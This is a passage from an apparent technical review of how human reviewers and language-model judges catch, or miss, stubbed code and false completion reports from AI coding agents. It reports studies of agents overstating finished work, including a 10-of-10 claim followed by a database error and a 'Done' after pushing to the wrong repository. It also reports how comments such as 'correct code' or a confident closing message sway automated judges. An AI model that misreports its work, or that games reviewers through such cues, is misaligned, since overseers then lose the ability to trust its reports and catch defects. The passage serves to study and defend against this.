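To measure how many stubs get through review, somebody has to compare a sample of merged changes with the original requests. Counting reverts, where a team undoes a change after merging it, undercounts them because someone has to notice a stub before the team can revert it, and even then the team may fix it another way. For example, if a change implements full refunds but stubs partial ones, a developer who notices will probably write the missing branch in a new pull request, since reverting the old one would also remove full refunds.

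### Workload and rare defects

Agents make pull requests easy to produce, but a person still needs time to read each one. Rahman and colleagues report that 26.6% of respondents who said AI-written changes are harder to approve mentioned the changes' size or number. Yu and colleagues found that the median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours in the records they examined. They suspect a growing queue, although this measure includes time when nobody is looking at the change. A queue gives reviewers competing tasks, which Parasuraman and Manzey associate with poor monitoring.

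Reviewers may also miss more stubs when stubs are rare, and signal detection theory shows how this can happen without any loss of skill or effort. Imagine a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible, and who regards accepting a stub and rejecting a good change as equally bad. If stubs are rare, most suspicious-looking changes are actually fine, so this reviewer should demand stronger evidence before rejecting one. In the standard model, the best threshold is

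c = ln((1 − p) / p) / d′

The next table applies this to the reviewer from the first section, whose ability to tell stubs from good work was d′ = 1.28.

| Share of stubs submitted (p) | Best threshold (c) | Catch rate | Over-rejection rate | Stubs merged per 1,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 74% | 26% | 130 |
| 0.10 | 1.71 | 14% | 0.9% | 86 |
| 0.02 | 3.04 | 0.8% | 0.01% | 20 |

When the share of stubs falls from a half to a tenth, the reviewer's catch rate drops from 74% to 14%, so an agent that leaves a fifth as many stubs reduces the number of merged stubs by only about a third. This result assumes that merging a stub and wrongly rejecting a change are equally bad. If merging a stub is nine times as bad, the best threshold in the middle row returns to zero and the catch rate to 74%.

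People behave somewhat as if they calculated such thresholds. In laboratory searches for a target among other objects, they miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Yu and colleagues mention two related effects: people's attention declines when they monitor something for a long time, and they respond less to an alarm that has often been false. A judge that rejects most good patches, as some of the models that Guo and colleagues tested did, could likewise lead reviewers to ignore its correct warnings.

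Reviewers also tend to underestimate how common stubs are, because they learn mainly about the ones they catch. If 100 of 1,000 changes are stubs and a reviewer catches half, they know of 50 and may conclude that 5% of changes are stubs, when the true rate is 10%. Unless users complain about the other 50, that belief would justify approving changes even more readily.

How far this applies to coding agents depends on how often they leave stubs. Nearly half of the GPT-5.4 attempts that Guo and colleagues examined had omissions, but those were attempts at difficult benchmark tasks. Developers often have an agent correct its work before they submit it, so reviewers may see far fewer omissions.

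### Ways to help reviewers check

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the machine's review only after the reviewer has submitted their own comments. The reviewer would then search the whole change without a list to steer them, and could still add whatever the machine had found. The researchers didn't test this order, but their results support it indirectly, since developers working alone covered more lines.

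Developers may not like having to review code before seeing the machine's comments. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar tried two versions of a review assistant, one that presented its review at the start and one that answered questions on request. They generally preferred having the review first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. This finding is about their preference, not how many defects they caught. A team could compromise by asking reviewers to write down the requirements and check the change against each one before opening the machine's comments.

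*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends labelling AI-written code where it is reviewed, because developers are poor at recognising it unaided, but warns that people may stop noticing the labels once nearly every change carries one. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, the label alone made no detectable difference to the verdicts, so a label may achieve little without a specific check attached to it.

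Yu and colleagues propose rotating reviewers, taking a second look when someone has approved many changes in a row, and showing reviewers the changes in their approval rate together with data on later defects. They haven't tested these measures. A long run of approvals may mean that the code was good, so the defect data are the most useful part of the proposal.

Some projects rely on written policies. Rahman and colleagues cite a survey by Hora and Robbes, who found rules about AI in 118 of 1,000 popular GitHub projects. About three quarters of those rules require a person to be involved. Such a rule makes clear who is responsible, but a developer can comply by reading the work report and pressing "approve". For the refund function, a more useful rule would require the reviewer to enter an amount, run the refund on the payment company's test system, and record how much money moved, since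 the reviewer can't get that result from the agent's report.

A team can also measure its catch rate by planting stubs. Someone replaces a working branch with a hardcoded return, submits the change for ordinary review, and makes sure that nobody can merge it. Airports similarly insert images of fictitious weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine. Planted stubs give reviewers feedback on what they miss and make stubs less rare, which should also counteract the prevalence effect. A small number of planted stubs gives only a rough estimate. If a team catches 10 of 20, its true catch rate probably lies between 30% and 70%.

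## How appearance sways language-model judges of code

An LLM judge reads the request and the code as one text and predicts how that text should continue. To produce a verdict, the model gives each possible next word a probability, and the program running it picks one, often the most likely. Some judges write out their reasoning first, then predict the verdict from a text that includes that reasoning. Nothing in this process runs the code unless the judge has tools.

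Anything in the text, including names, comments and layout, can therefore make a "yes" more or less likely. These are often useful evidence, since most functions called `refund` do refund something, but a stub has them too. The hardcoded refund function has the expected name, an `amount` parameter, a docstring describing refunds "in full or in part", a check on the amount, and the same "ok" that `cancel` returns. A finished version would have all of these and one more call to the payment provider.

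*DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by agents, contains a more confusing example. A function called `resolve_prereleases` only raises a not-implemented error. Below it is a function with almost the same name, a proper docstring and sensible logic, but nothing calls it. A judge that looks for the right logic will find it in this unused function.

### A comment that calls the code correct

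Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, measured how much a judge's verdict depends on features that don't affect what the code does. For each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), they took 200 problems from beginners' programming contests, each with one correct and one incorrect human-written solution. They removed all the comments, then made one of six superficial changes and asked six models whether the code was correct. The table shows GPT-4o's results for C++.

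| Change to the code | Correct solutions accepted | Incorrect solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 58.4% |
| A comment reading "correct code" | 94.8% | 49.0% |
| A comment implying an expert author | 91.0% | 57.6% |
| A comment implying a beginner | 85.3% | 64.2% |
| Comments that misdescribe the task | 67.1% | 74.5% |
| Variable names of 24 random letters | 89.1% | 52.8% |
| One extra function that nothing calls | 86.5% | 59.2% |

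A two-word comment at the top of the file led both judges to accept more incorrect solutions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more susceptible, and its catch rate in C++ fell from 79.3% to 63.5%. Both models also accepted more correct solutions. By the measures from the first section, they became more lenient but no worse at telling good code from bad. GPT-4o's discrimination stayed about the same (d′ went from 1.5 to 1.6), while its threshold moved towards acceptance (c went from 0.5 to 0.8). Claude's d′ also hardly changed, and its c rose from −0.2 to 0.3.

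In this experiment, the comment appeared equally often on good and bad code. Agents that describe nearly all their work as complete create roughly the same situation, and a team could compensate by making the judge stricter. If such comments were more common on unfinished work, they would also make it harder for the judge to tell finished work from unfinished work.

Comments that misdescribed the task had the largest effect on GPT-4o. In Java, they cut the share of correct solutions it accepted from 86.5% to 59.8%. The model evidently gave the description a lot of weight even when the code contradicted it. This makes it more likely to reject a correct function with an outdated comment, and probably more likely to accept a stub whose docstring matches the request.

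### Long names and uncalled functions

Random variable names make code harder for people to read, but they made most of the judges more lenient. Moon and colleagues tested names of different lengths with Gemini 2.0 Flash on the Python problems. One-letter names made the model stricter, while names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and the leniency grew with length. Moon and colleagues suggest that the model treats long names as a sign of sophistication, which is possible but hard to verify.

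Adding one uncalled function had mixed effects. GPT-4o rejected more of the incorrect Python solutions (67.2%, up from 63.1%) but fewer of the Java ones (58.8%, down from 63.3%). Adding eight made Gemini more lenient on Python. It accepted 89% of correct solutions, up from 80%, and rejected 47% of incorrect ones, down from 64%. These programs were about six times as long, so length alone may explain the difference. An agent's pull request often has helper functions and tests around the part that matters, which could make a stub look like part of thorough work.

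Moon and colleagues also had Gemini write test cases before judging the code. The "correct code" comment then lowered Gemini's catch rate by 6.7 points instead of 11.7. However, Gemini's accuracy without the added comment fell from 71.6% to 66.8%, because it rejected many more correct solutions.

Larger models weren't consistently more robust. The misleading comments changed GPT-4o's accuracy more than GPT-4o mini's, and the larger Llama model's accuracy more than the smaller one's. But all six models are old, and newer ones may rely less on comments.

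### Descriptions that come with the code

Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, changed the judge's instructions but not the code. The judge had to pick the better answer in each of 5,352 pairs of answers to programming tasks, where one answer was right and the other wrong. The instructions sometimes described the two answers, for example by calling one a refined revision and the other the original draft. The answer shown first usually got the more flattering description. The judge saw each pair in both orders, so the researchers could distinguish better judgement from a preference for whichever answer had the more flattering description.

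For Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, a small model specialised in code, the results on tasks that involved writing code were:

| Description of the first answer / the second answer | Accuracy when the first is right | Accuracy when the second is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 44.3% |
| Refined revision / original draft | 86.9% | 16.8% |
| Confident tone / hesitant tone | 92.6% | 8.4% |
| Long and detailed / concise | 30.4% | 72.1% |

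When the instructions called the first answer confident, the judge picked it about 92% of the time, whether it was right or wrong. Calling an answer long and detailed made the judge less likely to pick it, so a judge doesn't always favour what sounds more thorough. On one hard problem, describing the first answer's tone as confident raised the probability of the judge choosing it from 1% to 71%, although the code was the same.

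The descriptions of tone also made the judge more consistent. It gave the same verdict in two separate runs 86% of the time, up from 59% without descriptions. Its average accuracy over both orders was close to 50% in either case, so a team that reruns its judge to check that its answer is stable could easily mistake this consistency for reliability.

A second small model, Qwen3 4B, showed similar but weaker preferences. Its figures cover only the 44% of cases in which it gave a usable verdict.

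Zhao and colleagues also report results for an unnamed GPT model, which would be closer to what teams use, but these results are faulty and can't count as separate evidence. For all 33 combinations of description and task, the GPT model's overall accuracy with the right answer first equals Qwen3's plus a fixed amount for each task (12.48 points for writing code, 8.50 for repairing it and 19.03 for writing tests). Two different models would not react to eleven descriptions identically to the second decimal. The study's reliable findings therefore concern only small models.

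### Judges that approve almost everything

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models as judges. Each model wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then judged whether every model's feedback was valid. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

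The models were grading comments about programs that everyone knew were faulty, so these figures aren't catch rates for stubs. But the models did have to compare a plain-English claim with what the code does, as a judge of the refund function must.

Such a judge can look accurate because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that correctly labels 96% of valid feedback and 25% of invalid feedback is right 91% of the time, while a program that approved all feedback would be right 92.5% of the time.

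Taking a majority vote of the 14 judges didn't help much, since it rejected only 19% of the invalid feedback. When Jain and colleagues let any four judges veto an item, the group rejected 31% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. They used the human labels to choose four as the threshold, so another team would need its own labels to set one.

Even a lenient judge can help a team estimate how much bad work it receives, provided that the team knows the judge's error rates. Jain and colleagues use the same relation as the merge-rate formula in the previous section. With m for the share of submissions the judge approves, it can be rearranged to

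p = (1 − r − m) / (1 − r − a)

Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 4% of good changes and accepts 75% of defective ones. If it approves 94% of all changes, about 9.5% are defective. If it approves 93%, the estimate rises to 14%, so small errors in the measured rates can change the estimate substantially. By fitting the rates of many judges at once, the researchers reduced their largest error from 17.6 percentage points for the worst single judge to 1.2. This method estimates how many changes are defective but doesn't identify which ones.

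### Judges that reject correct code

Jin and Chen (2026) found nearly the opposite in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*. They gathered more than 700 short Python tasks, each with a correct solution and a buggy one, and asked five models whether the code met the written requirement. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and a corrected version if the answer was no. The table gives the results on HumanEval, one of their three sets of tasks.

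| Judge | Correct code rejected: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | Buggy code accepted: verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 59% | 73% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 34% | 36% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% | 23% | 34% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 87% | 84% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36% | 31% | 49% | 6.7% | 4.9% |

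All five models accepted few of the buggy programs, but rejected at least a quarter of the correct ones even with the shortest prompt. Asking for an explanation made three models stricter and two slightly more lenient. Asking for a fix as well made every model stricter than when it was asked only for a verdict.

The request for an explanation must itself have made the judges more likely to find fault. The prompts required the verdict before the explanation, and a model writes its text in order, so the explanation couldn't have influenced the verdict. Instructions for what to do "if your answer was NO" may suggest that there is something to find. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a judge reasons first.

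Jin and Chen classified 4,190 explanations that language-model judges gave for wrong rejections. In 48% of them, the judge claimed a logic error or a missing step, often without giving an input that would show it. In another 14%, the judge invented a requirement. A judge's complaint about missing work is therefore weak evidence that a change contains a stub.

When the judges correctly rejected buggy code, their explanations identified the kind of bug more often for missing logic (81%) than for any other kind. This seems to contradict the earlier evidence that models overlook omissions, but it counts only bugs that the judges had already caught. The judges also blamed missing logic for other kinds of bugs. In one program, a loop stopped at the wrong number, and the judge described this as a missing part of the algorithm. This habit could raise the 81% figure, because a judge that often blames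 missing logic will be right whenever logic really is missing.

The verdict and the explanation sometimes contradicted each other. Another model found 147 such contradictions in Gemini's answers. In 88% of them, Gemini had accepted the code while describing defects in it. A pipeline that reads only the yes-or-no verdict would discard those descriptions.

To reduce wrong rejections, Jin and Chen ran the judge's proposed fix alongside the original code. If both passed the tests and gave the same outputs, a program changed the judge's "no" to a "yes". On average, this cut wrong rejections on HumanEval from 55% to 16%, and no model's acceptance of buggy code rose by more than 2.5 points. But the method needs good tests. In the shop, a judge might correctly reject the hardcoded refund function and add the missing call to the payment provider. Both versions would pass the agent's two tests and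 return "ok" for a partial refund. Unless a test checks the provider's record, the program would overrule the judge and accept the stub.

### How both findings can be true

The next table shows discrimination (d′) and threshold (c, positive for a lenient judge), calculated from the published rates with the formulas in the first section. The row for a typical judge is approximate because it uses the 25% and 96% limits that Jain and colleagues give.

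| Judge and task | Catch rate | Over-rejection rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical judge, feedback on student programs | 25% | 4% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, feedback on student programs | 54% | 16% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o, contest solutions in Python | 63% | 15% | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval, verdict only | 98% | 26% | 2.6 | −0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, MBPP tasks, verdict only | 93% | 59% | 1.3 | −0.9 |
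| Claude Sonnet 4.5, MBPP tasks, with explanation and fix | 95% | 62% | 1.3 | −1.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught more invalid feedback than any other judge in the Singapore experiment, but only because it rejected more feedback overall, including valid feedback. Claude looks far stricter than the typical judge in the top row, but it discriminates only slightly better on MBPP, another set of short Python tasks. Much of the apparent conflict comes from the judges' different thresholds for rejection.

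The task matters too. GPT-4o accepted 37% of the incorrect contest solutions but only 2% of the buggy HumanEval programs, and its d′ was nearly twice as high on the HumanEval programs. Contestants wrote the incorrect solutions, while the HumanEval bugs were deliberate alterations to working code, which may be easier to notice. The prompts also differed, since Moon and colleagues had the judge reason before answering. Nobody has run the same judge with the same prompt on all these tasks, so we can't say how much each difference contributed.

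A prompt that makes a judge stricter on one set of code may have a different effect on another. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) compared model graders with two human graders on student code from two real exams. Changing the prompt shifted the model's grading on both exams, but in different directions.

A judge's strictness or leniency on short programs does not show how often it accepts stubs in a pull request. The patch-only reviews by Guo and colleagues' models, described earlier, are closer to that case. The newest code judge named in this section's studies is Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a team using a more recent model has to measure its judge's acceptance rates itself, ideally on both planted stubs and finished changes.

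### Judges that grade their own model's code

A team may well use the same model to write code and to judge it. Researchers have repeatedly found that models favour their own answers, a bias known as self-preference. This would make a model more lenient when reviewing a stub it wrote itself.

Self-preference may be smaller than it first appeared. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a model often favours its own answer to a question it got wrong. A model that couldn't solve a question may also fail to recognise another model's wrong answer to it. When they allowed for this, only 51% of the examples in earlier findings still showed statistically significant self-preference. But those examples accounted for nearly 90% of the measured effect, so the correction mostly removed weak cases.

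Labels can produce a similar bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate sets of rules for a story, which have no writing style that could reveal their author. Without labels, self-preference disappeared. A judge scored a set higher when it was labeled as the judge's own and lower when it was labeled as another author's, whether or not the label was true.

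Zhao and colleagues found that such a label had little effect on judgments of code. Telling Qwen3 that its own model family had written the first answer changed its accuracy on code-writing tasks by less than two points in either order.

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) compares how many programs a judge approves with how many pass their tests, separately for each model that wrote them. If the judge approves more programs by its own model than work, it is overestimating them. But this measure can hide errors, because a judge that approves five broken programs and rejects five working ones appears unbiased. It also can't distinguish favouritism from a shared misunderstanding. If a model interpreted "refund" as a full refund when it wrote the function, it may interpret the request the same way when it judges the result. Hiding the author's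 name would remove any effect of the name, but it wouldn't correct the misunderstanding, whereas using a different model as the judge might, if that model interprets the request differently.

### What the rubric asks for

Many judges use a rubric, a list of criteria or verdict categories. In *LMR-BENCH* (2025), which tests whether agents can reproduce research code, the judge chooses between "incorrect logic", "logic correct but subtle errors" and "completely correct". The middle category covers code with the right main algorithm but other mistakes "or omissions". The refund function would fit there, since full refunds work. The judge would have detected the stub, but a team that treats the middle category as a pass would still accept the function.

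A rubric can also reward form directly. If it gives one point each for clear names, documentation, structure, tests and required behaviour, the hardcoded refund function could score four out of five. In *Evaluating and Achieving Controllable Code Completion in Code LLM* (2026), the judge's prompt directs it to function definitions, data structures, the steps of the algorithm and control flow. These criteria are closer to what the code does, but the stub still has a function definition and a plausible condition, so the judge has to check what happens after the condition.

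Judges who share a rubric can agree without having checked the work. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had three leading models grade answers from 32 others, with 105,600 evaluations in total. The judges' rankings of the 32 models had a correlation of 0.99, but for individual answers the correlation was 0.72. Giving the judges only a common rubric structure reproduced 62% of their total agreement. The answers weren't specifically code, but a team that merges one change at a time relies on individual verdicts, on which the judges agreed less.

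Specific requirements seem more useful to a judge than general qualities. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a judge with a rubric rejected 219 (43.5%) of 504 patches that had passed tests reproducing the original bug. Incomplete implementation accounted for 7.3%, including patches that fixed only some of the affected places. Some rejections were mistakes. For five patches, the judge mentioned compilation errors even though the code had passed its tests.

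The judge's instructions can also warn against relying on appearance. *D2K-Bench* (2026), which grades programs for graphics processors, tells its judge not to infer the implementation from names or comments. The rule is sensible, but a judge may not follow it.

A team can check whether comments and docstrings sway a judge by submitting the same change with and without them. Removing them from the hardcoded refund function doesn't change what it does, so if the judge accepts only the documented version, the docstring probably made the difference. One pair of verdicts could differ by chance, so the team should repeat the comparison on many changes. A judge that gives the same verdict both times may still have missed the stub.

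## Grading the agent's report instead of the work

The agent's work report often influences the verdict more than the code does, even though the report, unlike a docstring, isn't part of the code under review. Anyone can read the report in a few seconds, while the diff takes minutes and the full trace may take hours. On GitHub, a pull request opens on its description, and the diff is behind a separate tab.

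The description also affects how people read the diff. Someone who has just read that the function handles partial refunds will assume that `if amount is None` separates full refunds from partial ones, and may not notice that the code pays out only one of them.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with developers who use coding agents. One described glancing at the agent's closing summary and seeing that "it did the right thing based on what it said", though this developer also looked over the method signatures before pushing any code. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026), which proposes a graphical display of an agent's changes, cites Passi's argument that nobody can usefully see everything an agent does, so any display has to be selective. When the agent writes the report, it chooses what to include.

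Some readers see only the agent's report. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that other agents rely on these reports too. An agent that resumes a long task starts from the previous session's notes, and an agent that delegates work gets back short summaries from its helpers. If a helper wrote the refund function, the main agent might be told only that refunds are finished.

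### A report with one false sentence

Suppose the agent delivers the hardcoded refund function with this report:

> I added a `refund` function to `shop/orders.py`. It uses the existing payments module and, like `cancel`, returns "ok". It handles full and partial refunds. I wrote two tests for it, and both pass. I didn't change any existing functions.

Only the report's third sentence is false. A reviewer can confirm the other four from the diff and the test log in about a minute, and each makes the agent look careful. A grader that scored the report by its share of true sentences would give it 80%. To check the third sentence, the reviewer has to trace what the function does with `amount`, which the report seemed to make unnecessary.

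### How often reports mislead

In the 20,574 coding sessions Tang and colleagues analysed, false reporting was the third most common kind of problem developers raised. In one session, a developer asked the agent to verify, item by item, that a task was finished and working. The agent answered that 10 of 10 parts were complete. The developer's next message was a database error about a missing column.

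False reports made up a growing share of the problems developers raised between February 2025 and April 2026, but agents may not have misreported more often, because developers raised fewer problems per message over the same period. The growth was not statistically significant within editor-based or command-line sessions alone, so some of it may come from the increasing number of command-line sessions, where false reports were more common. Tang and colleagues could count only the false reports that a developer noticed and complained about.

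Yang and colleagues sampled 435 reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' sessions with coding agents, and checked each report against the preceding conversation and tool records instead of waiting for complaints. One researcher labelled the claims and another checked the labels. In 162 reports (37.24%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records established, and 57 reports had three or more such claims. The developers had all chosen to publish their logs, so the rate may differ in companies. Many of the false or unsupported claims also had nothing to do with missing work.

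Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims by type of error, drawing on cases in which a user had challenged the agent and the agent had admitted the error. Of these claims, 235 (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. The next table gives the three forms the overstatement took, with an equivalent of each for the refund function. Two claims count in more than one row.

| Form of overstatement | Claims | Equivalent for the refund function |
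|---|---|---|
| The agent claims that the job is complete, but a part is missing | 110 | "Refund support is complete" |
| The agent promises behaviour under a condition that the code doesn't handle | 71 | "Staff can enter any amount" |
| The agent treats an intermediate result as proof that a feature works | 56 | "All tests pass, so refunds work" |

The other claims misreported a measurement or a check, credited work to the wrong file or version, or gave a faulty technical explanation. These proportions come from errors that a user noticed. A false claim about a missing branch is harder to notice than a failed build, so such claims may be more common than the first row shows.

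Agents sometimes make claims that their own records contradict. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which coding agents build, extend or improve other agents. The paper compares 61 final reports with the recorded actions, files and feedback. The records contradicted nine of the 40 reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol stated that its final program produced the required output for both trial cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run.

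Those nine are probably a small part of the misleading reports. On the tasks that required building a complete agent, the agents' work averaged 11.2 out of 100 on hidden cases, yet the records contradicted only six of the 23 completion claims. Wang and colleagues didn't count a report as false just because the work later failed, and an agent that never tried the missing behaviour leaves no record that contradicts its claim.

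### A database repair that did nothing

One of Yang and colleagues' cases closely resembles a stub:

1. A user told the agent that the program was failing because database tables were missing.
2. The agent added calls to a routine that should create the tables at startup. It reported that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program need them.
3. The user restarted the server and got the same errors.
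4. When the user objected, the agent reread the routine and found that it discarded every piece of the SQL (the language for database commands) that it should have run, because each piece began with a comment.

The following sketch, which is not the project's code, shows how this can happen:

```python
schema = """
-- Stores saved checkpoints
CREATE TABLE checkpoints (id INTEGER);
-- Stores users
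CREATE TABLE users (id INTEGER);
"""

for piece in schema.strip().split(";"):
    if piece.strip().startswith("--"):   # skip comments
        continue
    database.execute(piece)
```

The loop splits the text at each semicolon, so every comment ends up in the same piece as the command below it. The rule for skipping comments then skips the commands too. The routine has the right name and finishes without an error but creates no tables.

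The agent had added the calls, as a reviewer could have confirmed in the diff, but its claim about their effect was false. A judge that compared the report with the diff might well have accepted that claim, but listing the tables after a restart would have exposed the fault.

In other cases, too, the agent had done real work. One agent updated a form component, ran a successful build and reported that all changes were in place, but the page used its own input fields instead of the new ones. Another tested a plugin with a mock client and assured the user that it should start normally, but the plugin hung on the user's next attempt. A third passed 225 tests, pushed its changes to the wrong repository and reported "Done".

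Clearing up such a problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, though half the cases took less than six minutes. A user who doesn't notice the problem spends no time on it and keeps the faulty code.

### Mismatches that reviewers notice

Reviewers do reject some changes whose descriptions don't match the code. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) scored 23,247 pull requests by agents and flagged 406 (1.7%) as mismatched. Projects merged 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the rest. Gong and colleagues also examined by hand 432 pull requests whose descriptions were at least partly wrong. In 45.4% of these, the main problem was that the description claimed changes the agent hadn't made.

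The gap in merge rates is smaller without GitHub Copilot, which opened 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests. Projects merged only 3.4% of those. For the other four agents combined, projects merged 62% of flagged pull requests and 82% of the rest, according to the published breakdown. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", so some of the flagged pull requests probably contained little or no work.

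Their score also can't detect a stub. It compares the length of the description with the size of the change, the kinds of files mentioned with those changed, and the wording with the type of task. The false refund report would score well on all three, because it describes a small new feature with tests and the diff contains one. The 1.7% therefore doesn't conflict with the 37.24% from Yang and colleagues, who checked individual claims.

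### Judges of false success

A false success is a failed task that the agent claims to have completed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested whether LLM judges can recognise false successes. Most of the material came from tau2-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database, and the task succeeds if the database ends up in the expected state. In a false success, the agent might tell the customer that a refund is on its way when the database has no record of it.

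Advani sorted the 1,730 failures among 9,876 traces by searching the agent's last message for phrases such as "has been processed" or "I cannot". This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 unclear cases. A human check of 200 cases agreed with the sorting 91.5% of the time. False successes made up nearly half of the failures in the airline and shop tasks but only 3% in the telephone tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This suggests that independent checks may discourage false claims, though the telephone tasks also differ in other ways.

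Advani measured the judges by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Like the main score for the judges of clinical notes, AUROC is the share of pairs that a judge ranks correctly, but here the two items in each pair are unrelated. Each pair has one false success and one real success, and the judge ranks it correctly by giving the false success the higher failure score. If a judge gives two false successes failure scores of 0.7 and 0.2, and two real successes 0.3 and 0.1, it ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing again gives 0.5.

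AUROC doesn't depend on where a team sets its threshold for rejection, so a lenient judge and a strict one can have the same value. Under the standard model from the first section, it is related to discrimination by

AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ converts a position on the standard normal curve back into a proportion. An AUROC of 0.64 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5, well below the 1.28 of the reviewer in the worked example.

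Five judges read about 200 false and real successes under five prompts. The "checklist" prompt listed five things to verify, and the "step by step" prompt asked the judge to go through the trace one turn at a time.

| Judge | Full trace | Last message removed | All agent messages removed | Checklist | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.494 | 0.458 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.576 | 0.590 |
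| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.538 | 0.500 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 | 0.517 | 0.535 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 | 0.522 | 0.513 |

No result exceeds 0.65, and several are no better than guessing. Advani also gave three of the judges the benchmark's task specification, including the expected actions, and the best score was 0.632. Advani concludes that the judges had the information they needed but failed to use it. However, the text traces kept only the first 300 characters of each tool result. If the judges received this shortened text, some of the evidence may have been missing.

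### How much the closing message matters

Advani attributes this to judges taking a confident closing message as evidence of completion. Three judges scored traces for failure on a scale from 0 to 1. Whatever the actual outcome, scores were 0.27 to 0.36 lower for traces that ended with a claim of success than for those that ended with an admission of failure, which means the judges treated an agent that admitted a failure more harshly than one that hid it.

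Some of that gap is reasonable, because an agent's admission of failure is good evidence that it failed. Removing the last message raised the scores from four of the five judges, by at most 0.08. The judges also ranked false successes as more complete than honest failures when they saw none of the agent's messages, so they must have been responding to something else in those traces, perhaps a recorded transfer to a human colleague.

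A smaller experiment isolates the effect of the wording. Advani used GPT-4o to rewrite the last message in 50 traces where the agent had admitted failure, turning it into a confident claim of success and leaving the rest unchanged. As judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict on 11 of the 45 traces that had contained a clear admission. The closing message alone can therefore mislead a judge, but it did so in only about a quarter of these traces.

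Advani repeated the main test on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps for email, payments or music. These agents wrote no closing message, but recorded either "success" or "fail" in a database. The judges saw only the list of calls the agents had made to the apps, and the best AUROC was 0.54.

That figure is weaker evidence than the first. All 1,879 AppWorld traces in the analysis were failures, though the agent had recorded success in 1,425 of them and failure in only 454. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task, and the correct answer was always no. A perfect judge would give both groups the same score, which produces an AUROC of 0.5. The AppWorld result therefore doesn't show that judges fail to recognise unfinished work.

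The tests show that several widely used models were poor at detecting false success in long customer service conversations. Current models may do better, since the newest judge tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is about a year old and the other four are older. Customer service also differs from code review, where the judge can read the code itself.

### Detectors that count words

Advani compared the judges with much simpler programs that count the words and word pairs in a trace and give more weight to those that occur in few traces (TF-IDF). A statistical model then learns from labelled examples which words tend to accompany false success. One such program takes about a millisecond per trace, while a call to an LLM judge takes around four seconds.

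On tau2-bench, the two versions reached AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.85 on tasks that weren't in the training data, clearly above the best judge, and both exceeded 0.9 on familiar tasks. But the programs don't check whether the work is complete. The words one of them relied on most include "has been" and "successfully", which were also among the phrases used to define a false success. When Advani hid the 30 most useful words, the results barely changed, so the programs evidently use other patterns as well.

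Advani reports that the detector finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge for the same number of flags. When each flags 10% of traces, the detector finds 72% of the false successes and the judge 13%. This comparison isn't fair to the judge. The share of false successes in a test set equals the flag rate times the precision, divided by the recall. With the published precision of 50% for the detector and 58% for the judge, that gives

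detector: 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72 ≈ 7%

judge: 0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13 ≈ 45%

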